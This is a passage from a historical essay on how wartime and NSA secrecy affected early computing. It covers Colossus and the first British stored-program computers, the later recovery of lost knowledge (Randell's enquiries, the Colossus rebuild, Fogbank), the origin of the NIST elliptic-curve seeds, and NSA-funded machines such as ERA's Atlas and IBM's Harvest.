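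NPL approved the project in March 1946 despite the secrecy. People in authority could vouch for the idea without explaining how they knew. In his covering memorandum, Womersley did not mention Turing's war work, but he did say that Edward Travis, the head of Bletchley Park, would support the machine.

NPL then had trouble finding engineers to build the ACE. Turing's ambitions were part of the difficulty. He wanted a large machine, and his colleague James Wilkinson doubted he would ever have wholeheartedly supported a small one. Turing took a sabbatical at Cambridge and moved to Manchester in the autumn of 1948, when the Baby was already running. NPL eventually built a reduced version, the Pilot ACE, which ran in May 1950.

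### Flowers and the telephone network

Flowers's group had more experience of large digital circuits than anybody else in Britain, but was under the strictest secrecy. In September 1945 Flowers and his colleague William Chandler began a six-week tour of American laboratories. They saw ENIAC, learned about the plans for EDVAC, and heard from Eckert how hard it had been to get a memory working. They could not mention Colossus and had to be discreet about how much they knew of digital electronics. Randell found no mention of Colossus in the extensive testimony from the later American lawsuit over the ENIAC patents, so the secrecy certainly affected the argument over who came first.

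There is less evidence that it affected what the group built. Soon after the tour, Gordon Radley, the head of Dollis Hill, moved Flowers back to the telephone network. Chandler and Allen Coombs, another Colossus engineer, were going to build the ACE for NPL, but the plan fell through. They later built MOSAIC, a computer for analysing radar data, and based it largely on an early version of Turing's design.

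Randell does not explain why the ACE plan collapsed, but it was probably because the Post Office needed its engineers for telephones. Ignorance can't have been the problem, because Turing had worked with Chandler during the war and wanted him and Coombs for the job. Flowers stayed at the Post Office after the ACE work stalled and left in 1964, when a company offered him the chance to develop electronic exchanges. This supports Haigh and Priestley's view of his ambitions, although he might have chosen differently in 1946 if he had been free to make his name with Colossus.

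Flowers later said that the wartime work had given engineers like him a new familiarity with logical switching, so they could build stored-program computers straight away when these "became known to us". By his account, then, the design for those computers came from someone else.

### Cambridge without Colossus

A British group at Cambridge built a computer using the American material alone. Maurice Wilkes attended the Moore School lectures in 1946 and came home with a clear idea of how to build a computer. He went to some of Turing's lectures on the ACE that winter but stopped because he disagreed with the design. His machine, EDSAC, stored numbers as pulses of sound travelling through tubes of mercury, and a circuit at the far end sent each pulse round again. EDSAC ran its first program in May 1949.

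Neither Randell nor Anderson mentions a Colossus veteran on Wilkes's project. The nearest link is Hartree, who helped win support for the project and may have seen the Colossi. Cambridge still finished only eleven months after Manchester, and its machine was built for regular scientific use, while Manchester's Baby was a small test machine. The two projects differed in too many ways for the gap to measure how much knowing about Colossus helped. But if that knowledge had saved Manchester many years, Cambridge should have finished much later.

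| Machine | People from the Colossus work | Main sources of the design | Memory | First ran |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manchester Baby | Newman, Good, Rees | Moore School lectures; von Neumann and Turing | Cathode ray tube | June 1948 |
| Cambridge EDSAC | None mentioned | Moore School lectures | Mercury tubes | May 1949 |
| Pilot ACE | Turing (at Bletchley Park, but not a designer of Colossus) | Turing's proposal, which cited the "First Draft" | Mercury tubes | May 1950 |
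| MOSAIC | Chandler, Coombs | An early version of the ACE | Mercury tubes | Early 1950s |

### What publication could have supplied

If Britain had published a full description of Colossus in mid-1945 and let visitors see the machines, other groups would still have lacked a practical large memory. Colossus stored changing data only in valve circuits, which needed one or two valves for each bit. Williams and Kilburn's cathode ray store held 2,048 bits in 1947. Storing that many in valve circuits would have taken between about 2,000 and 4,000 valves, roughly as many as in a whole Colossus or more. The cathode ray store came out of radar work, as did much of the early work on mercury tubes.

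They also would not have got the stored program from Colossus, because it did not have one. When Newman was asked in 1975 about Turing's idea that a machine should do one thing if the answer is 0 and another if it is 1, he replied, "We didn't have that you see."

A lack of money doesn't seem to have delayed anyone for long, though publicity for Colossus might have made it easier to raise. Newman had his grant more than a year before there was a memory to build a computer around. According to Anderson, Newman spent only about £850 in the first year, well under his budget, partly because TRE was paying Kilburn's salary. The £20,000 for construction was eventually spent on a building.

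Publishing details of Colossus would have helped most by giving engineers confidence in large valve circuits. Many engineers in the early 1940s believed that a machine with thousands of valves would break down too often to be useful. The Colossi had shown otherwise by 1944. But the people in charge of the Manchester and NPL projects already knew this, and after February 1946 everyone else could learn it from ENIAC.

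The Colossus engineers did have something to teach about reliability, though. Haigh and Priestley note that the first Colossus was doing useful daily work within two months of delivery, while comparable machines seem to have needed about a year. The Army struggled to get any useful work out of ENIAC for more than a year after moving it in 1947. Some of the British methods were simple. Resistors varied a good deal from their stated values, so the engineers sorted them into groups and used only one group in any given circuit. They ran each new machine for a week or so to weed out bad valves. They also wired some critical valves in directly, because the sockets gave more trouble than the valves. A published manual of such methods could well have saved other builders months of fault-finding.

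### How long a delay?

The Manchester Baby first ran in mid-1948, so publishing the details of Colossus in mid-1945 could have brought the stored-program computer forward by at most three years. The real saving must have been much smaller, because the builders had to wait for a working memory. The Baby was running about eight months after its memory became reliable, so knowledge of Colossus could not have shortened that stage by much.

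Publishing Colossus might have drawn good engineers into computing sooner. NPL did not ask TRE about memory until May 1946, and an earlier start on memory would have been valuable. But the need for a large memory came from the stored-program design, which was reaching Britain in 1945 anyway. The evidence supports a delay to the first stored-program computers of a few months at most, and quite possibly none. Other groups may have lost a few more months making their machines reliable.

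Copeland's decade would therefore have to come entirely from later effects building up. Nobody can rule this out, since a small early lead can grow. But Britain had a lead in 1948 and 1949, with the first two machines in the table, and that lead did not bring the personal computer forward by close to ten years. Personal computers depended on cheap microchips, and eight machines that counted holes in paper tape would have done little to make those arrive sooner.

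Colossus also had some benefits for later computing despite the secrecy. It gave Newman his interest in electronic computers, and without the codebreaking project he might well have stayed in Cambridge and gone on with pure mathematics. The engineers who built MOSAIC had trained on Colossus. Randell considers it an important source of the energy Britain put into computing after the war.

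## What knowledge was lost, and what did it take to recover it?

The secrecy around Colossus may have delayed computing by only a few months, but it left very little evidence of what had happened. In 1970 the machine's name was still secret, Flowers had burned his papers, and the people who had built it were bound not to talk. Historians and engineers have since recovered most of the story, over about fifty years.

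### Randell's enquiries

Brian Randell, a computer scientist at Newcastle University, did more than anyone to recover the history of Colossus, though he had not set out to do so. In about 1971 he was collecting documents for a book on the origins of computers when a colleague asked why Turing was missing from his list (Randell, 2012, *A Turing Enigma*). Turing's mother could tell him little more than that her son had worked at Bletchley Park. Randell then found that Jack Good had listed a "classified, electronic" British codebreaking machine in a 1970 paper on the future social effects of computers. Donald Michie supplied the names Colossus and Robinson. Flowers wrote that the machines were top secret and had never been declassified, but he described them in outline.

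Randell next wrote to the prime minister, Edward Heath, who turned him down in January 1972 because the operation "still has important current implications" (quoted in Ward, 2013, *The road to uncovering a wartime Colossus*). But Heath also promised that officials would commission a detailed, classified report on the machine. Don Horwood, one of the Colossus engineers, wrote it in 1973. Randell's request had led the government to record again some of what Flowers had burned, while engineers still remembered it.

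In 1974 the government relaxed its ban on mentioning the intelligence that came from Bletchley Park, and Randell tried again through a former head of GCHQ. The Public Record Office opened some photographs of Colossus and a short explanatory note on 25 October 1975. Officials also told the designers what they could discuss and let Randell interview them, on condition that he submit his account for approval. They mainly asked him to remove any explicit statement that the machines had been for codebreaking. He could still cite popular books that said so, so most readers probably understood what the machines were for.

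Randell presented the paper in June 1976 at a conference on the history of computing in Los Alamos. John Mauchly, who had helped design ENIAC and believed it was the first electronic computer, was in the audience. Allen Coombs, who had taken over running the Colossus project from Flowers, also attended, and at an extra evening session Randell had to keep him from revealing too much.

The codebreaking methods stayed secret much longer than the hardware. The *General Report on Tunny*, the codebreakers' 1945 account, did not reach the public archives until 2000. GCHQ was still releasing photographs in January 2024, eighty years after the first Colossus arrived at Bletchley Park.

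### The errors that secrecy left

The people Randell interviewed were remembering events from thirty years earlier, without their files. Few had known much about work outside their own group, and many had deliberately tried to forget. They disagreed so much about the order in which the Robinsons were developed that Randell had to work out the chronology with cross-referenced index cards.

Some of the mistakes are easy to spot now. Michie dated the first installation to December 1943, but wartime documents put the delivery in January 1944. Flowers, in a 1983 article on the design of Colossus, remembered Bletchley Park as sceptical of his proposal. He could not have checked his memory against Newman's favourable memo of March 1943, which was still secret. His version, a better story in which a lone engineer proved the experts wrong, became the standard one.

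Writers outside the project had even less information. Frederick Winterbotham's *The Ultra Secret*, the 1974 book that made Bletchley Park famous, linked the codebreakers' "new science of electronics" to a bronze-coloured machine he had seen early in 1940. Colossus did not exist then, so he had probably seen an electromechanical bombe. In 1977 a BBC television series explained Colossus to a large audience but showed the wrong German cipher machine, a Siemens instead of a Lorenz. According to Randell, nobody corrected this for a number of years.

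Secrecy also allowed claims to survive because nobody could check them. Randell had begun by investigating a claim by Lord Halsbury, who had run the government body that financed several early British computers. Halsbury said that a wartime meeting between Turing and von Neumann was one of the most important events in the evolution of the computer, but he could not remember where he had heard this, and he believed that both men had been working on the atomic bomb. Randell never found evidence of such a meeting and now tends to think it a legend. He has also told Ward that ENIAC was the eleventh computer, not the first. That is right only if each of the ten Colossi counts as a computer, which Haigh and Priestley deny.

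### Rebuilding the machine

In 1993 Tony Sale set out to build a working Colossus at Bletchley Park, a fairly direct test of how much engineering knowledge had survived. By his own account, he started with eight wartime photographs and some fragments of circuit diagrams that engineers had kept against the rules. He worked out the frames' dimensions from the photographs. Arnold Lynch, who had designed the original tape reader, was still alive and designed it again. Other veterans also helped, and Sale had a supply of suitable valves and parts from old telephone exchanges, which had used the same kinds of component.

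Sale called Horwood's report "absolutely essential", according to Randell. Wartime papers released by the NSA in the mid-1990s also helped. They included a description of Colossus in use, written by an American who had been posted to Bletchley Park.

A basic version of the rebuilt Colossus ran in 1996, and by 2007 Sale's team had a complete Mark 2 that could work on real Tunny messages. The original engineers had built the first Colossus in about a year. The comparison is unfair to Sale, who had volunteers instead of a wartime laboratory, but it gives a rough idea of how much time the missing drawings added.

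In the rebuild, Sale and the veterans recovered a working design, but some circuits may differ from the ones Flowers used. Where no diagram survived, they had to work out a circuit that would do the same job. Coombs died in 1995 and Flowers in 1998. A team starting in 2010 would have had better documents, including the *General Report on Tunny*, but hardly anyone to ask about the hardware.

### Fogbank and the loss of skill

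Sale's dependence on veterans fits the argument in MacKenzie and Spinardi's 1995 paper on the possible "uninvention" of nuclear weapons. They reasoned that if building a bomb were mainly a matter of having the right information, the first bomb should have been easy to design once physicists understood the principle, and later countries should have needed much less time. Neither happened. People at Los Alamos initially hoped the design job would be fairly small, but the laboratory employed thousands by the end of the war. The Soviet Union had a detailed description of the American plutonium bomb from spies, and Britain had scientists who had worked at Los Alamos, yet both took longer to reach their first test than the wartime project had.

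A bomb also needs plutonium or enriched uranium, which a poorer country would be slow to produce however good its designers were, so MacKenzie and Spinardi also relied on interviews with American weapon designers. The designers said that their computer programs did not settle whether a design would work. Somebody had to judge how far to trust the results, and they had learned to do this over years of working with older colleagues and comparing predictions with nuclear tests.

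The United States accidentally lost much of its knowledge of how to make Fogbank, a classified material used in several American nuclear warheads, including the submarine-launched W76. The Y-12 plant in Tennessee made Fogbank until 1989. About a decade later, the government decided to refurbish the W76 and needed more. The Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, reported in 2009 that the nuclear weapons agency had kept few records of the process and that almost all the staff who knew it had retired or left. The agency spent about $69 million on the problem, and the refurbishment was delayed by at least a year.

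Los Alamos explained in its weapons journal in 2009 that staff had reconstructed the old process for making Fogbank, built a new plant and followed the steps, but the product was not right. They eventually traced the fault to one of the raw materials. Modern cleaning removed an impurity that Fogbank needed and that the old cleaning had left in. The original workers had never known the impurity was needed, and had set an upper limit for it but no lower one.

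So better records would not have been enough, because nobody knew the missing information when the records were made. Continuous production would have preserved the knowledge in practice, at least until somebody improved the cleaning. This case goes a little further than MacKenzie and Spinardi's, because the designers they described had the skill themselves, even if they couldn't write it down. But the outcome also limits their argument, since the agency recovered the material within several years and ended up understanding it better than the first makers had. Unlike someone starting from nothing, the agency knew the material could be made and had old samples to compare with the new.

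### The elliptic-curve seeds

Colossus and Fogbank were entirely secret. For the elliptic curves, the government published everything except where a few numbers, the seeds, had come from, and that omission alone caused trouble for more than a decade.

Elliptic-curve cryptography is a form of public-key cryptography that much of the internet uses to prove that websites and software are genuine. Each of the curves at issue is the set of whole-number pairs (x, y) that satisfy

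y² = x³ − 3x + b (mod p)

where p is a large prime number and "mod p" means that only the remainder after dividing by p counts. A rule for adding points lets a user start from a public point P and compute kP, which is P added to itself k times. This is quick even if k is enormous. Working back from kP to k is supposed to be impractical, so k can be the private key and kP the public one. For certain values of b, however, working back is easy. Whoever chooses b therefore has to be trusted, or has to show that the choice was innocent.

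*A Riddle Wrapped in an Enigma* (Koblitz and Menezes, 2015) describes how the NSA came to choose the curves. In 1997 researchers announced a new class of weak curves, and an American standards committee decided to include some random curves, which would be unlikely to belong to any special class discovered later. Checking a random curve required counting its points, which was still very hard, and the NSA's representative offered to supply suitable curves. To show that nobody had picked the coefficient b by hand, the NSA supplied a 160-bit number, called a seed, with each curve. Anyone could put the seed through SHA-1, a function that is impractical to reverse, and check that the result led to the published b. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) adopted the curves in 2000.

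This procedure stopped the NSA from choosing a weak curve first and then finding a seed to match. But the agency could still have tried seeds until one produced a curve with a weakness that only it knew about. In *How to manipulate curve standards*, Bernstein, Chou and colleagues (2015) demonstrated this harmlessly by searching for values of b that began with the characters BADA55EC, which happens about once in four billion tries, instead of for a real weakness. They found one for each of three standard curve sizes, using graphics processors and a checking procedure designed for speed. The NSA had neither in 1997, so the experiment shows that the approach works in principle, but not that the agency had enough computing power to use it.

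Many cryptographers were ready to suspect the NSA by then. In September 2013 the *New York Times* reported, based on documents leaked by Edward Snowden, that the agency had put a backdoor in a standard random number generator called Dual_EC_DRBG. The generator also used elliptic curves, and it came with two unexplained points, P and Q. Anyone who knew a number k for which Q = kP could predict its output.

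The NSA could have answered the suspicion about the seeds by explaining them, but it seems to have lost the explanation. *Cloud of suspicion lifted from NIST curves* (Cook, 2026) recounts that Jerry Solinas, the NSA mathematician responsible, told Daniel Bernstein in 2014 that he had put a humorous English message through a scrambling function and had forgotten the message. In one version of the story, the message was "Jerry deserves a raise." Solinas had tried every similar phrase he could think of, and his old computer was gone. *Claude reveals ECDSA curve origins* (Anthropic, 2026) includes another recollection, that Bob Reiter wrote the code and did not remember the details either. When Steve Weis, a security engineer, filed a public records request, NIST replied that it had "no documents that are responsive" (Weis, 2019, *Origin of FIPS 186-4 Elliptic Curves over Prime Field SEED Parameters*).

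Solinas died in early 2023. That October the cryptography engineer Filippo Valsorda offered $12,288 to anyone who could find the phrases. He asked password crackers to guess them in *Announcing the $12k NIST Elliptic Curves Seeds Bounty*, but warned that some of the recollections might be wrong.

In October 2026 an Anthropic employee gave an internal version of the company's AI model Claude the problem of how the NIST elliptic curve seeds had been generated, without mentioning the theory that they were derived from phrases (Faridi, 2026, *Anthropic's Claude AI Resolves Decades-Old Mystery Of NIST Elliptic Curve Seeds*). The model had the answer in less than half an hour. It found a pattern in the bits of the seeds, worked out the internal state of the random number generator that had produced them, and ran the generator backwards to its starting point (Antipov, 2026, *Claude за полчаса раскрыл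 тайну чисел от АНБ*). The generator was drand48, an ordinary one from the C standard libraries, and its starting value was the time on the computer's clock.

Valsorda (2026), in *The NIST Elliptic Curves Seeds Bounty Has Been Claimed*, wrote his own program to check this and got the same seeds. The program starts drand48 with the time in seconds since the beginning of 1970, takes 20 bytes at a time as a candidate seed, and rejects each candidate that does not give a valid curve. These are the results for the five curves in the bounty:

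| Curve | Time on the clock (UTC) | Published seed | Valid candidates skipped before it |
|---|---|---|---|
| P-192 | 18 May 1997, 14:45:34 | 139th candidate | 0 |
| P-521 | 8 August 1997, 01:12:04 | 1,136th | 0 |
| P-256 | 16 August 1997, 01:52:34 | 1,842nd | 1 |
| P-384 | 30 August 1997, 14:50:08 | 2,688th | 0 |
| P-224 | 3 April 1998, 12:52:07 | 7,026th | 3 |

This cannot be a coincidence. The internal state of drand48 has 48 bits, so it can produce at most 2⁴⁸ different 20-byte sequences, out of 2¹⁶⁰ possible seeds. The chance that an arbitrary seed is among them is at most one in 2¹¹².

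### How much the answer settles

Koblitz and Menezes had already argued that a backdoor was implausible. If the NSA had known how to break one in 2⁴⁰ of the 256-bit curves that everybody else thought safe, it could have found one by trying about 2⁴⁸ seeds. But there would then be about 2²⁰⁹ weak curves, and it is hard to believe that outside researchers would have missed such a huge class for decades. In 2017 Bernstein and Tanja Lange described a cleverer search that needed a class of only 2⁶¹ weak curves. Koblitz and Menezes accepted that they had overstated the difficulty, but estimated that this search would take at least 2⁸⁶ basic operations, almost certainly too many for the NSA in 1997.

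The timestamps make the argument much stronger. Two years contain about 63 million seconds. Valsorda generously allowed the NSA to pick any of those seconds and any of the first 16 valid curves after it, which gives about a billion choices, or 2³⁰, compared with the roughly 2⁷⁰ that the Bernstein and Lange search needed. Even with the one-in-2⁴⁰ weakness, the chance that any of the billion choices would be weak is about one in a thousand. This doesn't prove the NSA's innocence, because it could still have found a curve with a weakness that affected one in a million. But a weakness that common would have been even harder to hide from everyone else.

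The seeds have no bearing on whether elliptic-curve cryptography is sound in general. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Identified, OpenAI Reproduced Elliptic-Curve Weakness* (2026) reports that Anthropic found a weakness in elliptic-curve cryptography that same October.

It is hard to say how much harm the missing record did. Cook thinks suspicion held back the adoption of the NIST curves. Koblitz and Menezes saw no noticeable decline in the use of elliptic curves after 2013, but they did see more work on replacements, and they suggested switching partly just "to keep everybody happy". Some of that work produced faster curves and was worth doing anyway, but the rest was needed only because one note about a clock had been lost.

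### Which losses were permanent

Knowledge of who deserved credit was recovered most completely, but late. Newcastle University gave Flowers an honorary doctorate in 1977, and *The Times* reported it prominently. He was 71 and had long since finished the work that an earlier reputation might have helped. Solinas died before his good faith was confirmed.

Both serious attempts to recover lost skills, for Colossus and Fogbank, succeeded. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because both projects had a known goal and a way to tell when they had reached it, and Sale had help from the original Colossus engineers. Also, nobody would try to recover a technique that everyone had forgotten.

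Most of the original drawings of Colossus are gone, but Sale was able to work around this because what a machine has to do limits how it can be built. The seeds likewise carried traces of the program that made them. Decisions and conversations leave no such traces, and the records of them look permanently lost. No document settles whether Churchill ordered the destruction of the Colossi. No one has explained why the NSA's program skipped about half of the valid seeds it reached. Valsorda suggests it may have been a bug, and the man said to have written the code does not remember.

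## How did the NSA's classified computers shape the commercial industry?

From 1946, the American codebreaking agencies hired private companies to build many of their machines. The companies could sell computers based on the same circuits as long as they kept quiet about codebreaking. Much of the engineering reached the market within a few years, although the purpose of the machines stayed secret for decades. Britain was stricter with its engineers. When Flowers toured American laboratories in 1945, he could not tell anyone that he had built a large electronic machine, let alone offer to sell one.

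Most of the evidence comes from two writers who had access to the agencies' files, and they draw different conclusions from it. *Influence of U.S. Cryptologic Organizations on the Digital Computer Industry* (Snyder, 1977) credits the NSA and its Army and Navy predecessors with a long list of firsts. Snyder had worked for them from 1936 to 1964. *It Wasn't All Magic* (Burke, 2002), by a university historian whom the NSA cleared to read its archives, is much less flattering.

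### The Navy's captive company

By the end of the war, the US Navy was building codebreaking machines with twice as many valves as Colossus, according to ETHW's *The Navy Codebreakers and Their Digital Computers*. But it was about to lose the people who designed them, and Joseph Wenger, who led the machine programme, could offer them little reason to stay in uniform. IBM and NCR, which had built many of the wartime machines, did not want more such work. Snyder explains that a contractor had to get its staff cleared and its premises guarded to build machines that only one customer would buy.

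Wenger's officers therefore proposed a private company that would rely on Navy contracts. They had trouble finding a backer until John Parker, an investment banker, offered them his factory in St. Paul, Minnesota. Engineering Research Associates (ERA) opened there in 1946. The Navy gave it an open-ended contract that let the codebreakers assign numbered tasks at short notice.

ERA had customers other than the codebreakers almost from the start, although Burke writes that the codebreakers thought of it as their "captive corporation". Its founders feared that Navy work alone would not sustain the company, and by the end of 1947 that work made up less than half of its business. ERA worked on air traffic control and agreed to develop a computer for IBM. These customers gave it a good reason to reuse what it had learned on secret projects.

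### The magnetic drum

The most important component that ERA reused was the magnetic drum, a spinning cylinder with a magnetic coating. Fixed heads along its length write data as tiny magnetised spots and read them when they come round again. A drum could hold far more than the valve memories of the time and kept its contents when the power was off, but the computer had to wait for the right spot to reach the head. The basic idea was neither secret nor new. The Computer History Museum's *Magnetic Drums* mentions a non-rotating version that the Austrian inventor Gustav Tauschek made in 1932.

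ERA began work on drums in August 1946. For an early model, its engineers glued magnetic tape to an aluminium cylinder and turned it about eight steps a second while recording. In October 1948 the company delivered Demon, a codebreaking machine that looked up data on a drum 34 inches across. Snyder believes Demon's drum was the first drum memory in practical use in the United States.

ERA had already published some of the research by then. One of its engineers, John Coombs, described the drum work at a national electronics conference in 1947, and in 1950 the company released a book on computing technology through a commercial publisher. The drum work therefore reached the open literature with almost no delay. Outsiders could read about the drum before the codebreakers had Demon, though its intended use remained secret.

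### Atlas

The codebreakers took the idea of a general-purpose computer from open research. James Pendergrass, a Navy mathematician, attended the Moore School lectures in 1946 and came back convinced that his unit needed one. A special-purpose machine could take two years to build, and by then the problem it was meant for might have disappeared. Pendergrass argued that one computer could do every job the existing machines did, and he wrote sample programs to prove it.

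ERA got the job as Task 13, and the codebreakers named the machine Atlas. Its design followed the one John von Neumann was promoting at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton, and ERA also borrowed from Whirlwind, a computer under construction at MIT. The plan was to use a fast electronic memory tube from RCA, but RCA could not get it to work reliably in time, so ERA used its drum memory instead.

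Atlas reached Washington in December 1950. It had 2,700 valves and, according to Burke, cost just under $1 million, perhaps three times the early estimates. It was ready for use about 90 per cent of the time, exceptional for a computer of that period.

The drum could have made Atlas hopelessly slow. A sales brochure from Engineering Research Associates for the commercial version gives the relevant figures. The drum held 16,384 numbers or instructions and turned once in about 17 milliseconds. They were in eight groups along its length, so 2,048 of them passed each set of heads per turn, or one about every 8 microseconds. An addition took at least 96 microseconds. If a programmer stored the instructions side by side, the next one had already gone past when the machine finished adding, and it had to wait for nearly a full turn. The cost of bad placement was therefore roughly

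17,000 microseconds ÷ 96 microseconds ≈ 180

The codebreakers spaced consecutive instructions around the drum so that each arrived just as the machine needed it, a technique they called interlacing. For additions, they left a gap of about a dozen places. Burke puts the gain in speed at more than 300 times. Interlacing made programming very laborious, because programmers had to work out the position of every instruction on sheets of paper two feet by three.

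### What ERA changed for sale

ERA called the commercial version the 1101, which is binary for 13, as a discreet reference to the task number. In the brochure, it told customers that the first 1101 had gone to "the United States Government" in 1950 and had needed only 16 hours of unscheduled maintenance in its first 500 hours. It did not mention the Navy, codebreaking or the name Atlas, and it suggested uses in engineering and statistics, such as solving simultaneous equations. The company stayed careful for years. Benson, who has compiled material on ERA's machines, quotes a product list in which the company named Atlas but described its application as classified.

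ERA probably removed very little from the machine itself. The codebreakers' 1947 design had close to forty built-in commands, and the 1101 had 38. Some of the commands the codebreakers wanted were useful to anybody. For example, shifting a number's digits to the left helped them imitate the stepping of a cipher wheel, but a scientist would not have found that command odd. Neither Snyder nor Burke compares the two sets of commands, so ERA may have dropped one or two that would have looked strange.

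The 1101 failed as a product. ERA built only one, for its own office in Arlington, Virginia, because a better machine, the commercial version of Atlas II, was on the way. ERA delivered Atlas II to the codebreakers in October 1953. Remington Rand, which had bought ERA by then, sold the commercial version as the UNIVAC Scientific 1103, and Burke says this machine anchored the ERA group's reputation as computer builders.

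Snyder follows several other machines from the agency into commercial products:

| Agency machine | Contractor | First delivered | Commercial result, according to Snyder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atlas | ERA | December 1950 | ERA 1101 (one built) |
| Atlas II | ERA | October 1953 | UNIVAC Scientific 1103 |
| Nomad | Raytheon | Cancelled June 1954 | Indirectly, the first Honeywell computer |
| Bogart | ERA, under Remington Rand | July 1957 | Features of the UNIVAC 490 and the Control Data 1604 and 160 |
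| Solo | Philco | March 1958 | Philco Transac S-1000 |
| Harvest | IBM | February 1962 | No commercial version; influence on the IBM System/360 |

The classified Atlas II and the commercial 1103 had essentially the same design, so the link between them is solid. Snyder says only that later machines borrowed or reflected some of Bogart's features. But engineers who moved between companies would have taken their experience with them, whether or not anyone copied a circuit. Coombs left ERA for IBM, and John Howard, another founder, joined Burroughs when it was entering the computer business. William Norris, a Navy codebreaking engineer before he helped start ERA, later led Control Data.

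### Harvest

Harvest was a much larger project, and less of it reached the market. In 1955 IBM was looking for government customers for Stretch, a computer meant to be far ahead of anything on sale, and offered to build one for the NSA for $3.5 million. Snyder says the agency considered this a bargain but turned it down because the fast memory and tape system were not ready and the design did not suit codebreaking. The NSA paid IBM to do more research on memory and tape and to study a different design.

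The Atomic Energy Commission, which ran the American nuclear weapons programme, did accept IBM's offer and signed a contract for a Stretch in 1956. The Commission needed fast multiplication, but the NSA needed to sift through enormous amounts of text. For the NSA's version, Harvest, IBM therefore added a unit that could take in two streams of characters, compare or combine them, and produce a third stream without a new instruction for each character. The agency's reviewers expected Harvest to be 100 to 200 times faster than existing equipment on most jobs. The NSA signed the final contract in April 1958, received the machine in February 1962 and used it for 14 years.

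IBM never intended to sell Harvest commercially, but Snyder argues that it influenced the System/360, the family of computers on which IBM built its business from the mid-1960s. He also says Harvest's tape system was the first completely automated tape library. IBM's designers described Harvest's logic in a chapter of a 1962 book on Stretch, so the ideas were available to competitors too. But it is hard to separate the lessons IBM took from Harvest and from Stretch, which it would have built for the Atomic Energy Commission anyway. The NSA's most distinctive contribution was probably the extra research on memory and tape.

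Burke is less enthusiastic about Harvest. He describes it as a "grand compromise" that resulted from political pressure on the agency, and as only a partial version of the computer the codebreakers wanted.

### Lightning

The Lightning research programme reportedly began at a cocktail party in July 1956. The NSA's director, General Ralph Canine, was tired of hearing that his analysts' work was outgrowing every new computer. "Build me a thousand megacycle machine!" he said. "I'll get the money!" Within days the agency had a plan to spend $25 million over five years. A thousand megacycles means a billion pulses a second, but the planners chose the looser goal of a system that could do its tests a thousand times as fast as current equipment. They hoped to achieve this mainly through faster circuits.

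Eight main contractors began work by June 1957, each on a different approach. Although the NSA funded the research, much of it was open. Snyder counts more than 160 articles in technical journals, 320 patent applications and 71 university theses.

Some of Lightning's research was used in working machines. Sperry Rand developed a faster diode that Harvest's memory needed, and the UNIVAC 1107 of 1962 used thin magnetic films, one of Lightning's subjects, for its fast memory. Snyder is sure that Lightning pushed companies to speed up their own research. But he concedes that most of the commercial computers that followed relied on transistors and integrated circuits, because these were easier to mass-produce. Several of Lightning's approaches, such as IBM's work on circuits at extremely low temperatures, did not lead to the next generation of computers because the industry had found something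 better. Secrecy can't be the reason, since Lightning's results were published so widely.

### Burke's contrary evidence

Burke thinks that asking what the NSA did for the computer industry, as Snyder does, obscures as much as it reveals. He prefers to ask what the industry "could not or would not do for NSA". In his view, the agency often built its own machines because nobody else wanted to, and many were of little use to anyone else.

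In March 1948 ERA put its best engineers on Hiawatha, an electronic machine to attack a Soviet cipher. It had a budget of $1 million and might have needed 40,000 valves, more than twice as many as ENIAC. On 11 April the Soviets stopped using the cipher, and the Navy cancelled the machine. Two years later ERA rushed out a series of machines called Robins to search another Soviet system for operators' mistakes. Fifteen of them ran two shifts a day for about five years, comparing a million messages with one another. They found 138 mistakes, and the cipher remained unbroken. Because the Robins could only compare messages, they had no obvious buyers outside the agency, even if their tape readers and counters were very good.

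The Army and Navy also duplicated a good deal of each other's work. After the war, each service's codebreakers designed a flexible machine for comparing messages and then built a computer. The Army did not want to copy the Navy's Atlas or depend on the Navy's contractor, so it produced Abner, which began work in April 1952. Some of this duplication was sensible because nobody knew yet which design would work. But the two services had orders to coordinate their research, and in 1949 the government merged their codebreaking units into the agency that became the NSA.

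The worst failure was Nomad, which the agency wanted to sort huge quantities of data. Raytheon won the contract in 1951. The machine was supposed to store as much data on magnetic tape as 2.3 million punched cards, and was expected to cost at least as much as six or seven Atlases. The tape started and stopped 100 times a second. After delays, overspending and the loss of key staff, the agency cancelled the project in June 1954. The project had produced only three test models of the tape drive, and Burke writes that millions of dollars were wasted.

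Snyder describes a better outcome for the same project. Raytheon offered a commercial computer based on Nomad two months later, then formed a joint company with Honeywell that produced Honeywell's first computer. Other Nomad engineers founded a company that sold ready-made circuit cards. Both accounts can be right, since the industry may have gained from a project that gave the agency nothing it could use. But Raytheon was already designing another computer before Nomad, so not all of its engineers' skill came from working for the NSA.

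The agency also depended on outsiders more than a list of its firsts suggests. Snyder's *Earliest Applications of the Computer at NSA* describes the agency's first successful use of an electronic computer, in July 1950, five months before Atlas arrived. The machine belonged to the National Bureau of Standards, a civilian agency.

### Did secret money speed up open computing?

Agency historians have a stake in the answer, since the NSA calls itself a "silent partner" of the computer industry. Burke reports that the agency declassified Snyder's history of its general-purpose computers partly because it wanted good publicity. Snyder was not allowed to discuss what the machines were for, or to say much about the special-purpose ones, so his account omits many of the failures. He was also writing about projects he had worked on. He qualifies some of his claims about NSA firsts with "believed to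 be", and at least one of his claims is wrong. He calls Solo "undoubtedly" the world's first fully transistorised computer, but a British laboratory at Harwell had one running in 1955, three years before Solo arrived.

Burke had no career at the NSA to defend, but he had to promise not to publish without its censors' approval. The agency released his book to the public only in 2013, with passages removed, so readers still can't check how useful some of the most specialised machines were to the codebreakers.

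Secret funding probably sped up open computing modestly, mostly before the mid-1950s. In 1946 the codebreakers paid a new company to spend years on magnetic drums, which hardly any private customers would have done, and the results soon reached conferences, a book and a commercial computer. This may have advanced American drum memories by a year or two, but probably not much more, because Manchester's engineers had added a drum to their own computer by 1949. The case is weaker for Harvest and Lightning, because IBM had another customer for Stretch and the industry went in a different direction from most of the Lightning research.

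Snyder's broadest claim, that the American computer industry might have started years later without government support, is easier to accept. But that support went far beyond codebreaking. The NSA was one large customer among several, including the Army, which paid for ENIAC, and the Census Bureau, which ordered a UNIVAC.

The Navy's money helped the industry more than the secrecy did. Established companies turned the work down partly because it required clearances and guarded buildings, and ERA could not tell buyers about the most demanding jobs its computer had done. The same sum spent openly would probably have helped the industry at least as much. But the Navy was paying to read other countries' messages, and it would hardly have funded ERA on those terms if the company had been required to publish everything.

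## What changed because public-key cryptography was first invented in secret?

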